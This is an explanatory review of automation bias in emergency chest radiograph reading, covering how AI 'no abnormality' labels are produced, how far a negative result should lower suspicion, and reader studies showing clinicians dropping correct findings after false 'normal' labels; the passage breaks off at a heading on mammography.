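# Automation bias in emergency chest radiograph reading: how an AI "no abnormality" result affects a clinician's quick read

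## Who reads an emergency chest radiograph, and what does an AI "no abnormality" result mean?

A chest radiograph is a flat X-ray image of the lungs, heart, ribs and surrounding tissue. Emergency departments order it for breathlessness, chest pain, fever and injury. The treating clinician often has to act on it before a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, has written a report. In some departments, that clinician now sees the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) program, which either marks suspected abnormalities on the image or labels it as having none.

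Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated result too much weight or to let it replace one's own checking. In this setting, its most worrying form is when the program labels a film clear although it shows disease, and a clinician who would have found the disease without the program misses it. The risk of this depends on how long the clinician is the only person who has read the film and on what the label means.

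### From request to disposition

*Radiology Protocols on the Acute Floor* (2021), from the English hospital group Brighton and Sussex University Hospitals, allows emergency staff to arrange a plain X-ray directly with the radiographer, who takes the image, without a radiologist vetting the request. It lists the usual reasons for a chest X-ray as suspected infection, breathlessness, coughing up blood, and chest pain where staff want to exclude a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). The image may therefore reach a screen in the department before any radiologist has considered the patient.

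The first person to interpret an emergency chest radiograph may be quite junior. According to *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs*, emergency readers range from interns to consultants and include nurse practitioners and physiotherapists, and the radiologist's report is often unavailable when they treat the patient. The paper is about injured children, but it says the same of adult departments. There is less specialist cover away from large hospitals. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a case report, describes outlying emergency departments where general practitioners staff the urgent shifts and every radiologist works at the central hospital. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* found that frontline doctors read films themselves because reports came late or not at all. In some departments,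 the radiographer gives an extra opinion by noting whether the image looks abnormal. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* dates this practice in the United Kingdom to 2004.

NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times*, guidance in force since August 2023, sets a maximum of 12 hours for the formal report on an emergency patient's plain film, and ideally less than four during working hours. Many reports take longer. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) covers X-rays of all body parts in inpatients and emergency patients: 33% had a report on the day of the test, and 57% by the end of the next day. For chest films, NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) gives a provisional median of two days for March 2026, with 28% reported on the same day. Those figures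 include films requested by family doctors and outpatient clinics as well as emergency films. The dataset counts in whole days, so a film taken at 11 p.m. and reported at 1 a.m. is recorded as reported the next day.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, timed 19,641 emergency examinations at a trauma centre in Taipei between April and July 2023. Radiologist reports took a median of 3.3 hours, and a quarter took more than 4.8 hours. The AI program took a median of 10.6 seconds to process the same films. An AI result can therefore be the only reading available for hours besides the clinician's own.

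Human reporting can be faster, but chest films do not always benefit. At Worcestershire Acute Hospitals Trust, another English group, radiographers report films in real time from nine to five on weekdays, but these are mostly films of limbs. NHS England also lets departments agree locally that certain examinations need no formal written report and get a standard automated text instead. In those cases, the treating clinician's reading may be the only one the film gets.

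In the meantime, clinicians may drain a pneumothorax, start antibiotics, order a computed tomography (CT) scan or send the patient home, often with little time to decide. Australian emergency departments aim to complete 80% of attendances within four hours, a target they have been missing. Michael Dinh, who directs an emergency care institute in Sydney, is quoted in The Medical Republic's news report *AI boosts emergency doctors' accuracy on chest x-rays* as saying that the delay leaves clinicians "sometimes under pressure to interpret results themselves". *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation, modelled on a South Korean department, that shows how directly the film informs disposition, the decision about where the patient goes next. Emergency physicians read each film and immediately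 indicated whether they had a clear impression for disposition. If they had none, they chose between discharge without more tests, follow-up at a clinic, and admission for further evaluation.

### How a tool arrives at "No Finding Detected"

The commercial product in that Korean study, Lunit INSIGHT version 4.7.2, is a simple example. Its neural network estimates the probability of each target finding in each region of the image. Target findings are the fixed list of abnormalities that the tool is built to detect, in this case lung nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and pneumothorax. The highest probability anywhere on the image becomes the abnormality score, which the program displays as a percentage below a heat map of the suspicious areas.

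The tool turns a score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold, which was 0.15, or 15%, in the South Korean regulator's own test of this algorithm. If a tool has K target findings with scores s₁ to s_K and thresholds t₁ to t_K, its output is negative exactly when s_k < t_k for every k. The label depends only on these comparisons, so with a threshold of 15%, a film that scores 14%, just below the threshold, gets the same label as one that scores 1%.

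In Kim and colleagues' cases, the scores separated films with and without a target abnormality fairly well, with medians of 59.3 and 3.35 respectively. Still, a quarter of the abnormal films scored below about 32, so the choice of threshold matters. On Huang and colleagues' test images, the tool caught 77% of rib fractures at a setting that allowed one false mark per image, and 88% at a setting that allowed three. They ran the tool at roughly the stricter setting. A threshold that gives fewer false alarms also misses more disease, and the person reading the label usually has no way to see which threshold the developer chose.

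The label's wording does not make this clear. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance*, tested a tool in Munich that looked for the same three findings plus pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. It marked suspected findings on the image with confidence values from 4 to 10. When it identified none of the four, it labelled the image "No Finding Detected". A hurried reader can easily take that as "normal", but it means only that none of the four findings scored above the threshold.

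A "no abnormality" output is an AI-negative result, and it is an AI false negative when the image does show disease. This can happen because a target finding scores too low to be flagged, or because the tool is not designed to detect that disease. The Munich tool, for example, is not designed to detect rib fractures or air that has leaked into the space around the heart and windpipe. Huang and colleagues' tool is designed to detect only rib fractures, so it could return a negative result on a film showing a completely collapsed lung and still be working as designed.

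At the other end of the market, the Harrison.ai product described in The Medical Republic can identify up to 124 findings. A list that long removes most of the obvious gaps, but it does not address low scores or detect illness that isn't visible on the film. The study behind that article included pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries, among its cases with normal X-rays. A negative result on such a film would be correct about the image, but it would not be a reason to send the patient home.

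Evaluations can obscure the difference between "nothing on the list" and "normal". Kim and colleagues excluded 23 of 411 patients because their images did not involve any of the three targets. The study kept 129 films as normal, so the 23 presumably showed something else. If so, it removed the films on which a correct "nothing on the list" would have misled a reader most. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, concludes that an AI-negative result cannot on its own exclude clinically significant findings. It cites an emergency sample in which the tool detected three of four pneumothoraces. How much a negative result should lower the probability of disease depends on the patient as well as the tool.

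### Who sees the result

The same algorithm can be used in different ways, and it can cause automation bias in the first reading only if the person making the decision sees its result. In their review of emergency radiology, Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, separate interpretive tools, which flag findings on the image, from triage systems, which move urgent studies up the radiologist's queue. A pure triage system never shows the treating clinician anything, so it cannot sway the first reading. It can still do harm, because a film without a flag may wait longer for its report, leaving the clinician's unaided judgement in place for longer. In Taipei the tool ran with its marks hidden from everyone providing care. That is a good way to measure a tool, but it cannot show how the marks would affect a reader.

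### Names for the errors

If a doctor normally traces the edge of each lung to the top on every trauma film, but skips that step when the screen reads "No Finding Detected", that is automation bias. This is true even if the film is clear, because the doctor has relied on the label instead of checking.

An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the software marks a pneumonia at the base of the right lung but not a broken rib, and the doctor treats the pneumonia without noticing the fracture. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated suggestion, as when the software marks a skin fold as a pneumothorax and the doctor inserts a chest drain the patient does not need.

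Anchoring is the influence of the first piece of information on later judgement, and it can happen without AI. For example, an ambulance crew hands over a patient with "a chest infection", and the doctor explains away a widened shadow around the aorta, a possible sign of a tear in its wall, because infection is already the working diagnosis. An AI label can act as an anchor if the reader sees it first. If the label appears after the doctor has formed a view, it did not anchor that view, though it can still overturn it.

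Agreement with a false "normal" label fits two of these definitions. It is an omission error because the software failed to flag the disease and the reader failed to find it. It is also a commission error because "No Finding Detected" is in effect advice to treat the film as clear, and the reader followed that wrong advice. The case for calling it a commission error is slightly stronger when the tool prints a label than when it leaves the screen blank. Two research teams can therefore classify the same event differently, and their omission and commission rates will not be comparable. The term "AI-induced miss" avoids this problem. It means disease that the reader would have reported unaided but does not report after an AI-negative result.

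That definition depends on what the reader would have done without the AI result, which is hard to establish. A doctor who agrees with a false negative might have missed the disease without the software too. To distinguish such a miss from one caused by the AI, researchers need to know how the same reader, or a comparable one, reads the same kind of image with no AI result in view.

### How a reader study works

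That comparison comes from a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same set of images once without AI and once with it. The researchers already know the true diagnoses, and they usually measure sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers call positive, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases that readers call negative.

Rudolph and colleagues had nine doctors read 563 emergency chest films without AI and then, about 12 months later, read them again with the AI's output. Three of the nine were trainees from other specialties with emergency experience. The long gap, or washout, is meant to let readers forget the images. It also gives trainees another year of practice, and any improvement from that practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the software.

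Kim and colleagues used the faster design. Seven emergency physicians read 388 cases unaided and saw the AI result for each case only after recording a first answer that they could not change. This design shows every reversal, including those from right to wrong. However, it tests AI as a second opinion, and an AI result shown from the start might affect physicians differently.

Studies also need true diagnoses to compare the readings against. In the Korean study, one emergency radiologist judged each film with a same-day CT scan available. In the Munich study, the diagnoses came from a majority vote of three radiologists and incorporated their AI-assisted readings, because the researchers expected those to be the most accurate. This is reasonable for most purposes, but it can hide errors when studying wrong negatives. If the AI result led two of the three radiologists to dismiss a real finding,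 the film would be recorded as clear and the miss would not be counted.

Reader studies contain far more disease than an ordinary shift, mostly because an unselected sample would need to be very large to include enough abnormal cases. Radiologists found rib fractures in 2.8% of Huang and colleagues' emergency cases. At that rate, a researcher would need about 3,600 cases to collect 100 fractures. Wrong negatives are even rarer. The tool missed a reported fracture in 148 of 20,908 cases, or about one in 140, so a set of 388 from the same source would contain about three, too few to show how readers respond to them. Researchers therefore often select cases to include more disease. The Munich team selected films so that each finding appeared in about 10% to 20% of them. In the Korean set, 66.8% of cases were abnormal, probably in part because every patient had also had a CT scan, which doctors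 tend to order when they already suspect something.

Enriching a study with abnormal films has little effect in principle on sensitivity and specificity, since each is calculated from only the abnormal or only the normal films, but it changes what readers expect. A reader who finds disease in two films out of three has good reason to keep searching after a "No Finding Detected" label. On a real shift, nearly every such label is right, and a doctor who has seen a few hundred correct ones may look less carefully at the next film with that label.

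## How much should a negative AI result lower suspicion?

A negative AI label can be right on nearly every film and still be a poor reason to stop worrying about a particular patient. Few emergency chest films show a pneumothorax, so a program that printed "no pneumothorax" for every film without analysing the image would usually be right. Judging whether a doctor relies too much on a negative AI result requires knowing how far that result should lower the doctor's suspicion.

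### The likelihood-ratio calculation

The calculation starts from the pretest probability, which is the probability of disease before the doctor knows the test result. It comes from the patient's history, examination and vital signs. The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) is the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds of disease:

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The negative likelihood ratio is the share of diseased films that the tool labels negative divided by the share of disease-free films that it labels negative. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and a negative result gives no information about whether disease is present. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more a negative result should lower suspicion.

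A tool with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89 has a negative likelihood ratio of 0.13 / 0.89, or about 0.146. These inputs are illustrative. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives almost the same pair for a product that detects broken bones, not for a chest tool. A patient with a pretest probability of 20% has odds of disease of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.146 gives odds of 0.0365 after a negative result, which is a probability of about 3.5%. The same calculation lowers a pretest probability of 1% to about 0.15%, and one of 50% to about 12.7%.

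So after the same "no abnormality" result, one patient has a risk of about 1 in 700 and another has a risk of about 1 in 8. If a doctor's initial estimate is 20%, treating the disease as excluded gives the result too much weight (automation bias), while staying at 20% gives it too little (automation neglect). Whether the remaining 3.5% risk is low enough to act on is a separate clinical question. It may be acceptable for a lung nodule that a later scan can pick up, but not for a pneumothorax in a patient about to go on a ventilator.

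The calculation applies only to findings the AI is designed to detect. For any other disease the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a 20% suspicion should stay at about 20%.

### Why a 99.7% predictive value can mislead

Many studies emphasise a different number, the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of negative results that are correct. It depends on p, the proportion of patients in the study who have the disease:

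NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

When p is very small, the last term almost vanishes and the NPV approaches 100%, even for a tool with poor sensitivity.

Silva Afonso, Gallardo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of an artificial intelligence-assisted system*, ran the commercial product ChestView on 346 randomly selected chest films from an emergency department in Alicante, Spain. It missed one of the four pneumothoraces and correctly called 338 of the other 342 films negative, so its negative predictive value (NPV) was 338 out of 339, or 99.7%. A program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have had an NPV of 342 out of 346, or 98.8%, without finding any of the four pneumothoraces.

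A negative AI result does not rule out pneumothorax in a patient whose doctor strongly suspects one. Silva Afonso and colleagues call a negative result for pneumothorax extremely reliable, and argue that it lets emergency doctors consider other causes with more confidence. That is reasonable for a typical patient in their sample, whose risk was about 1% before the AI result. But their counts give a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.25, so a patient who started with a 50% risk would still have a risk of about 20%. The ratio is also uncertain, because the sample had only four pneumothorax cases and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 19% to 99%.

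EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports a 2026 comparison of seven commercial tools on chest radiographs from 5,235 adults, 1.4% of whom had a visible tumour. The least sensitive tool detected only 20.8% of the cancers. Because so few of the adults had a visible tumour, the tool's negative predictive value (NPV) must still have been at least 98%, whichever of the reported specificities it had.

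Researchers disagree about what to infer from such figures. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a 2024 evaluation of emergency films, cited a high NPV as a reason to consider AI for screening, although the tool's sensitivity for nodules was only 33%. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) found NPVs of 93% to 100% in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, but warned that these do not show that the tool can safely exclude disease by itself, and the arithmetic supports their warning.

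A negative result is also less reassuring about whether the film shows any abnormality at all. In Alicante, 34% of the films were abnormal. Of the 247 films on which ChestView found no abnormality, 42 (17%) were abnormal, so a completely negative result halved the risk.

### Two negatives on the same film

A clinician's own reading of the film is also a test result. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 20% pretest probability, so 200 have the disease, and the clinician reads with 62% sensitivity and 88% specificity. These inputs are also illustrative. The clinician misses 76 of the 200 diseased films and correctly clears 704 of the other 800. Among the patients the clinician clears, 9.7% have the disease.

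If the AI tool from the first example also reads these films, and its errors are independent of the clinician's, it also misses 13% of those 76 films, or about 10, and clears 89% of the 704, or about 627. After two negative reads, the risk is about 1.6%.

But some films are hard for both the clinician and the AI. Suppose the AI still misses 13% of diseased films overall, but misses 25% of the ones the clinician missed. Then 19 diseased films get two negatives instead of 10, and the remaining risk is about 2.9%. In the worst case, the clinician would also miss all 26 diseased films that the AI misses. The risk after two negatives would then be about 4%, no lower than after the AI-negative result alone.

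All of this assumes that the clinician actually reads the film. In practice, radiologists may combine AI results with their own reading quite differently, and a doctor who sees the AI label first and simply agrees with it has not added a second test. The risk is then 3.5%, even though the AI result and the doctor's reading are both negative.

When the AI and the clinician tend to miss the same abnormalities, two negative reads are less reassuring, but automation bias can also cause fewer additional misses. It can only cause a miss when the clinician would have found the abnormality unaided. With independent errors, the clinician would have found about 16 of the AI's 26 misses. With the heavier overlap, the clinician would have found only 7.

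There is good reason to expect AI and doctors to miss some of the same abnormalities. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,707 chest films from a referral hospital in Ankara with CT scans of the same patients. Even with the CT scans to guide them, radiologists judged that 44.6% of the 3,573 abnormalities on CT were not visible on the films, including 75% of the nodules, 46% of the fractures and 23% of the pneumothoraces. Many of the abnormalities that were not visible were minor, such as nodules under 6 mm, but neither a doctor nor a program can be expected to find them on the film.

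Clinicians also miss findings for reasons that don't affect software analysing only the image. Huang and colleagues reviewed rib fractures that emergency physicians had overlooked and found that some patients had come in about something else, some had only mild pain, and some had more urgent injuries elsewhere.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often AI and a physician miss the same findings. The study included 920 adults who had a chest film and a CT scan in an emergency department in Mardin, Turkey, between March 2025 and February 2026. A commercial AI product, hChestXR version 1, read the films, as did one emergency physician with ten years' experience, who saw neither the AI output nor any clinical information. The physician missed 468 of the 1,232 findings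 on CT, and the AI missed 123 (26%) of those 468. The AI missed 27% of all findings, so overall it did no worse on the ones the physician missed than on the rest. The illustrative 25% above meant heavy overlap only because that tool missed just 13% of findings overall. If suspicion starts at 20%, the study's pooled counts put it at 2.7% after both the physician and the AI read the film as negative, almost exactly the figure expected if their errors were independent.

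That result is encouraging, but it probably understates how often the doctor and the software miss the same abnormality. The study included only patients who had a CT scan, and the hospital's doctors could see the AI output when they decided whether to order one. If a film looked clear to both the doctor and the software, the patient was less likely to have the scan that would have revealed what both had missed. The result is also based on a single physician.

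In the same data, the AI missed 333 findings, 210 of which the physician had found unaided. A false "normal" from the AI could have led the physician to reverse any of those 210 correct readings.

### What current tools miss

A tool's sensitivity varies so much between findings that a single overall figure is of little use at the bedside. The table shows Damar and Yaman's results for each target finding, with likelihood ratios and remaining risks calculated from their counts.

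| Finding on CT | AI sensitivity | Physician sensitivity | AI negative likelihood ratio | A 20% suspicion falls to | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90.8% | 50.8% | 0.09 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 82.0% | 71.4% | 0.19 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Rib fracture | 77.2% | 46.5% | 0.23 | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Lung opacity (any abnormal white area) | 75.9% | 76.3% | 0.25 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
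| Consolidation | 74.7% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Nodule or mass | 63.3% | 32.7% | 0.37 | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 58.2% | 55.6% | 0.43 | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 58.0% | 54.0% | 0.44 | 9.9% | 21.0% |

A negative AI result is strong evidence against pneumothorax here. It only halves the risk of pulmonary oedema, so clinicians should still suspect oedema in a breathless patient with signs of heart failure. Even when the physician and the AI agreed that there were no nodules, the evidence was weak, since both missed more than a fifth of them.

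Basar and colleagues tested the same version of the same software on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, and mostly got higher figures: 91% for fractures, 77% for nodules and 74% for oedema. The two studies differed in their patients and in what they counted. Basar and colleagues counted only abnormalities that radiologists could see on the film, whereas Damar and Yaman counted everything on the CT report. The higher figures are the right ones for judging how well the software reads films. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient has a broken rib should use the lower ones, because they take into account fractures that can't be seen on the film.

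#### Pneumothorax in patients lying down

Damar and Yaman excluded films taken with portable equipment, which many of the sickest patients need. When a patient lies flat, air in the chest tends to collect at the front and base of the lung instead of at the top, where it is easier to see. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a Fujifilm product on films of emergency and intensive care patients lying on their backs. The films included 114 sides of the chest with a pneumothorax on CT and 340 without. Sensitivity was 61.0%, far below the 90.8% in the table, and specificity was 94.3%.

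The software missed mostly small pneumothoraces. It detected 97.4% of those more than 35 mm deep on CT, but only 44.9% of smaller ones. It did better in the upper part of the lung (69.5%) than in the lower part (37.5%), and the odds of detection were about 84% lower when the patient was rotated on the film. By these figures, a negative result would lower a 20% suspicion of a large pneumothorax to about 0.7%, but a 20% suspicion of a small one only to about 13%.

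The AI's tendency to miss small pneumothoraces is less alarming than its overall sensitivity suggests, because doctors can often observe a small traumatic pneumothorax without draining it. These misses matter more for patients on a ventilator, who can deteriorate if the diagnosis comes late. The AI and the clinician may also miss the same cases. The trainees in the study, reading unaided, found 71.4% of the large pneumothoraces but only 46.8% of all pneumothoraces, so they had trouble with the small ones too.

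#### Rib fractures

Huang and colleagues' software had a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 93.3% on 23,251 emergency imaging studies from 2023. These figures are close to the rib fracture result in the table. Sensitivity in routine use was about 15 percentage points lower than the 89.5% measured on the developers' own test set. The NPV was 99.2%, largely because only 2.8% of cases had a fracture. The negative likelihood ratio was about 0.27, so a negative result would lower a patient's chance of a fracture from 50% to about 21%.

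The software's true sensitivity is uncertain because the study used radiologists' reports as the correct answer. The researchers checked 11 selected cases in which the AI had marked a fracture that the report did not mention, and CT confirmed a fracture in seven. Counting such fractures would raise the software's sensitivity. But if the radiologist and the software both missed a fracture, the study recorded a correct negative, and counting those missed fractures would lower the sensitivity. Without a CT scan for every patient, nobody can say which correction is larger.

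#### Differences between products and settings

None of these ratios carries over safely to another product. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues ran two commercial tools on the same films and counted only visible abnormalities. The first tool identified 78.1% of patients with a fracture and the second 23.3%. The second tool's sensitivity for pleural effusion fell from 72.3% on standard films to 44.7% on portable ones, while the first tool's barely changed. In Alicante, ChestView found only 40.4% of consolidations, so its negative result should lower a suspicion of pneumonia only slightly.

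How much a negative result should lower suspicion also depends on the AI's threshold. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), lowering the pneumothorax threshold from the developer's 0.208 to 0.079 raised sensitivity among hospital inpatients from 76% to 96%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. At the lower threshold, specificity was 71.4% and the negative likelihood ratio was about 0.06. The ratio would have been at least 0.24 at the developer's threshold.

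The tool in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026) is an extreme example of this trade-off, with a sensitivity of 96.9% across all findings and a specificity of only 63.9%. Its negative result would lower a 20% suspicion to about 1.2%, but it would wrongly flag more than a third of normal findings as abnormal.

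## Does a wrong "normal" result make readers miss disease they would have found?

Several experiments, mostly with radiologists, have tested how often an AI false negative leads readers to get wrong a case they would otherwise have read correctly. In the experiment closest to this question, false "Normal" labels led radiologists to miss cancers they had almost always caught without AI. That experiment was small, however, and a later one suggests that some readers are far more easily swayed by the AI than others.

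### Four readings of the same 90 films

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists in Rhode Island read the same 90 frontal chest radiographs on four occasions between September 2020 and January 2022. Half of the films showed a lung cancer confirmed by biopsy, and the other half came from patients whose CT scans showed no nodule or mass. For each film, the radiologist decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan. The researchers counted a miss when a radiologist did not recommend one for a patient with cancer.

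The AI was fake, and Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, chose the result for each film. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter on a video call read it aloud. Twelve results were wrong. Four films with cancer were labelled "Normal" and eight without cancer were labelled "Abnormal". This gave the fake AI a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%, which would be believable for a real product. The radiologists thought they were helping to compare several real AI programs.

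The radiologists had no AI result in the first session. The AI results were identical in the other three sessions, but the researchers told the radiologists either that the results would stay on file or that they would be deleted. In the last session, the results would stay on file, and a box also outlined the suspicious area on every film labelled "Abnormal". The table gives the error rates on the 12 films with wrong labels, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

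| Condition | Cancers missed (4 films labelled "Normal") | False alarms (8 films labelled "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Misses rose significantly in all three AI conditions. They were less common with the box than without it (p = 0.04), although the box cannot have pointed anyone to the missed cancers, because films labelled "Normal" never had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other films and left radiologists with more attention for the films without them. Believing that the AI result would be deleted made less difference. It lowered misses from 33.0% to 26.7%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13),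 and false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). The researchers think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI result when the disagreement stays on record.

### What 20 readings can support

The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that the experiment might be about the readers' own behaviour. The remaining five readers and four falsely "Normal" films gave 20 readings per condition. The figures of 2.7% and 33.0% are estimates from a statistical model of the repeated readings, since raw percentages from 20 readings could only be multiples of five. They correspond to about zero or one miss in 20 without AI, and four to seven with it. The evidence that false labels caused misses is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many they caused, and one or two unusual films could have shifted the result considerably.

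The unaided session always came first, so any change in the radiologists over those 16 months could be confused with the effect of the AI. But they missed more cancers when the sham AI wrongly labelled films normal, raised more false alarms when it wrongly labelled them abnormal, and became more accurate on the films it labelled correctly. Fatigue or a general change in caution would not produce that pattern. Greater reluctance to recommend CT scans, for example, would have led to more missed cancers but fewer false alarms.

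The benefit of the box is less certain because the box session always came last. The radiologists had already read the films three times by then, and familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions varied between readers, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

A radiologist can reasonably change a correct answer after seeing an AI result. Of the 41 films labelled "Normal", four showed cancer, which gives the label a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.11. The label should therefore have lowered a radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10%, or from 90% to about 49%. Most doctors would still want a CT scan at either of these lower risks, and whether to recommend one was the radiologists' only decision. When reading unaided, they had recommended a scan for nearly every one of these four cancers. Dropping the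 recommendation suggests that they gave the label too much weight, although they knew only that the program's overall accuracy was good, not its exact error rates.

Bernstein and colleagues deliberately put the wrong labels on films that radiologists were likely to read correctly. They argue that this made the effect look smaller than it would be in practice, because a confident reader is harder to sway. That may be true of each reading, but a real tool would also miss disease on films that readers get wrong unaided, and those errors wouldn't lose a diagnosis. The experiment is better evidence of how often radiologists abandon a correct reading than of how many diagnoses they would miss because of a real tool's errors.

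The task also differed from reading on an emergency shift. The radiologists had no clinical history, believed that the patients were outpatient smokers aged 55 to 75, and often did the readings on days set aside for research or administration. Unlike these readers, a doctor who has just examined a breathless patient with no air entry on one side has a reason to doubt a "Normal" label. No patient could be harmed, which may also have made it easier to go along with the AI. An experimenter read out the AI result and the readers gave their answers to that person, which may have put more pressure on them to agree than a label on a screen would. All six readers are among the paper's authors, but they learned the study's real purpose only after their last session.

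### One reader in three

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, reversed the order of the sessions. Three radiologists in Japan first read 180 chest films with simulated AI boxes around suspected lung nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. Twelve of the films showed a nodule but had no box anywhere, equivalent to an AI false negative.

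One radiologist read eight of those 12 films correctly unaided but only two with the AI display. The other two did slightly better with the display, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. Their gains partly offset the first reader's drop, so the group total fell only from 20 correct readings out of 36 to 17.

That radiologist's answers matched the AI display on about 95% of all the films. This often helped. On the 48 unboxed films without a nodule, the radiologist's accuracy was 97.9% with the display and 64.6% without it. But the other 12 unboxed films, a fifth of the total, did show a nodule, and agreeing with the display on those meant missing it. With three readers and 12 films, the study is too small to show how common such readers are, but it suggests that an average effect may come from a few people who change their answers often rather than from everyone changing occasionally.

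### Real AI models of different quality

Both of those experiments used invented AI results. *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used real models at Seoul National University Hospital. One author worked for Lunit, an AI company. Twenty thoracic radiologists and ten trainees first read 120 chest films without AI. Half of the films were from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then split the readers into two groups of equal skill. In the second session, one group had a high-accuracy model and the other a low-accuracy model, and none of the readers knew that there were two models.

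Readers' area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the better model but stayed at 0.75 with the weaker one. Readers changed their diagnosis to follow the better model in 224 of 334 cases (67%) and the weaker one in 229 of 386 (59%). These totals apparently cover the cases in which the model's result differed from the reader's. Readers followed the weaker model nearly as often, though it brought no overall gain in accuracy. Some of those changes probably corrected errors while others introduced them.

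*High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a radiologist with 17 years' experience who correctly marked a mass in a 65-year-old man's right upper lung as cancer. The weaker model labelled the film normal, and in the second session the radiologist called it normal too. CT showed a 3 cm mass, which proved to be an invasive cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) includes a similar case with a commercial product. AI also helped a radiologist with 16 years' experience in Lee and colleagues' study, who missed a 6.8 cm cancer unaided but found it after the better model had marked it.

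Single cases like these cannot prove that the AI caused the change, because experts sometimes change their answer just from seeing the same image again. Lee and colleagues had no group that read the films twice without AI, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

The models' errors also help explain why readers would often have missed the disease even without a wrong "normal" result from the AI. The better model was right on every film classed as easy, 85% of those of intermediate difficulty and only 39% of the hard ones. The weaker model scored 95%, 45% and 28%. Most of a good model's errors are on films that unaided readers also find difficult, while more of a weaker model's errors are on films that a competent reader could have read correctly alone. Readers seem to trust the two models almost equally, so a weaker model may do more harm than its extra misses alone would suggest.

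### Clinicians who had the whole case

Emergency doctors usually read a chest X-ray alongside other information about the patient. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A real AI model used the X-ray and other patient data to score each cause from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely).

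The researchers focused on scores they had identified as potentially harmful, about 89% of which were wrong. In 31% of these decisions, clinicians working without AI failed to treat a disease that was present. When the scores were displayed, this rose to 41%. The increase is smaller than in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, and the clinicians made many more errors without AI, as one would expect on difficult cases.

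Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned other clinicians to a version that withheld these scores and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These clinicians failed to treat disease that was present in 42% of decisions, just as often as those who saw the scores. The cases without AI always came first, so something else about the later cases could have made both groups treat less. The researchers offer another explanation, that clinicians took the missing score as a hint that the disease was absent. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55% when the program displayed the wrong scores but was 41% when it withheld them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment than that a false reassurance leads to missed disease.

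### An early warning from mammography

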